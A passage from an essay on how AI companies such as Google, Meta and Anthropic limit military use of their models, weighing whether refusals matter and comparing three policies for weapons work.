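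In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The day before the news broke, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Google to refuse such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Next Web described the contract as having no exceptions like Anthropic's, but a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quotes reported wording that the system "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the reported terms, Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify the report.

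Google still turns some work down. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Google can refuse work without a published rule, but without one, outsiders can't predict its next refusal or hold the company to it.

SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, has the loosest public terms of the four. SpaceXSI (2026) forbids users to develop biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction, to "critically harm" human life, or to destroy property. Those rules presumably prohibit firing a missile at someone, but they may allow designing one for a lawful buyer.

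Meta's terms matter most for open-weight models, because a license is nearly the only control a company has once people have downloaded the files. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it can't see what users of a downloaded Llama model type or what they get back. Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama 2 even though the license forbade military uses, GZERO Media reported. Licenses work better on companies that a court can force to comply. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American agencies and contractors, and named Lockheed Martin as one of the contractors it was working with, according to Deccan Herald.

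A license like Llama's therefore mostly restrains people who respect licenses. And Meta released its newer open model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. That standard license puts no limits on what people use the software for.

### When one refusal still matters

Project Maven suggests that refusing military work just moves it to another company. Google left and Palantir took over, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Anthropic's refusal in February looks even less effective, since the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI the same day.

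But signing a contract is quicker than replacing a product. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, so a refusal can delay work by months and add the cost of rebuilding and retesting whatever depended on the old model. The Pentagon has learned from this. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. With several suppliers in place, the next refusal will cause less disruption.

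The Pentagon can replace Claude with another leading model, but an armed group that loses access to every leading company's models has to use an open-weight one. In Anthropic's drone tests, the open-weight model was far worse than Claude Opus 5 at hitting moving vehicles. Refusing to help the public with weapons therefore gives real protection for as long as that gap lasts, which may not be long.

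A refusal can also set an example. OpenAI adopted limits that resemble Anthropic's, at least in name, and tightened its terms on surveillance within days of signing, after public criticism. Google's reported contract mentions both subjects of Anthropic's limits, in weaker language. The companies might have done this anyway, but Anthropic's refusal gave employees and journalists something to compare the other contracts with, which very likely made some difference. Punishing Anthropic sets an example too, and Dorsey and colleagues worried that other suppliers would conclude that responsible design is bad for business.

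None of this would matter to someone who thinks that helping to kill people is simply wrong. A doctor who won't take part in an execution doesn't change her mind because another doctor is available. Believing that a killing is wrong is a good reason to refuse to help with it, but Amodei doesn't believe that defending Ukraine is wrong.

### Three policies

Much of the argument about Anthropic fails to distinguish three policies. The company could refuse weapons work for everyone, refuse it for the public but allow some for approved governments, or allow any lawful use. Anthropic's practice is closest to the second, since it bans weapons work for the public but has special terms for the Pentagon. Dellinger wants Anthropic to refuse everyone, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow it any lawful use.

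The best argument for refusing everyone is that Anthropic can't check what armies do with Claude. It can be sure of keeping a promise not to supply them, but not a promise that they will behave well. Refusing everyone also removes any temptation to loosen the rules for a large contract.

Under this policy, the manager would keep nearly all the duties in the advertisement. The definition of an autonomous weapon would matter much less, because Claude would also be barred from work on weapons that need human approval. But the manager would have to decide where weapons work ends and other military work begins, and apply that distinction to customers who currently use Claude to plan operations. Some refusals would be painful, because Claude would have to refuse work on Ukraine's air defenses just as it would refuse to help a man arm a toy drone with a grenade.

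Approving some governments has the advantage of fitting how most people think about force. A state may lawfully own missiles that a hobbyist usually may not. The policy lets Anthropic help a democracy under attack, turn away a dictatorship, and attach conditions. Anthropic's published criteria for choosing government customers are a reasonable start.

It is also by far the most work. Somebody has to decide which governments qualify, and what happens when an approved one starts a war of aggression or cancels an election. The manager would need a definition of autonomy that covers supervised weapons, and a standard for how carefully officers must review targets. Most of all, the policy needs a way to check how approved governments use Claude, because otherwise Anthropic would just have to trust them. OpenAI's principles include audit logs, misuse classifiers and access for government oversight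 officials, and Anthropic could ask for something similar, perhaps with cleared outside auditors. If Anthropic can get such checks, this seems the best of the three policies, because it's the only one that can treat Ukraine's interceptors differently from an unlawful attack and from a weapon that the law doesn't yet adequately cover. If it can't, the case for refusing everyone becomes a lot stronger.

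The case for allowing any lawful use is that elected legislators write the law, and courts and voters can correct them. A company rarely knows the classified facts behind an operation, so its judgment may well be worse than the military's. Soldiers would also know in advance what the tool will do, instead of discovering its maker's ethical limits during a mission.

But Anthropic would have to decide which countries' laws count, since Russian law presumably lets Russians build drones for their own army, and so it would again be choosing between governments. If it extended the policy to the public, licensed missile makers and home gunsmiths could use Claude, and the manager would spend more time on permits and export rules than on flight software. The manager would also have little say about autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them. If the Pentagon wanted Claude to choose its targets,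 the manager could warn that the model wasn't reliable enough but would have no rule that prohibited this use.
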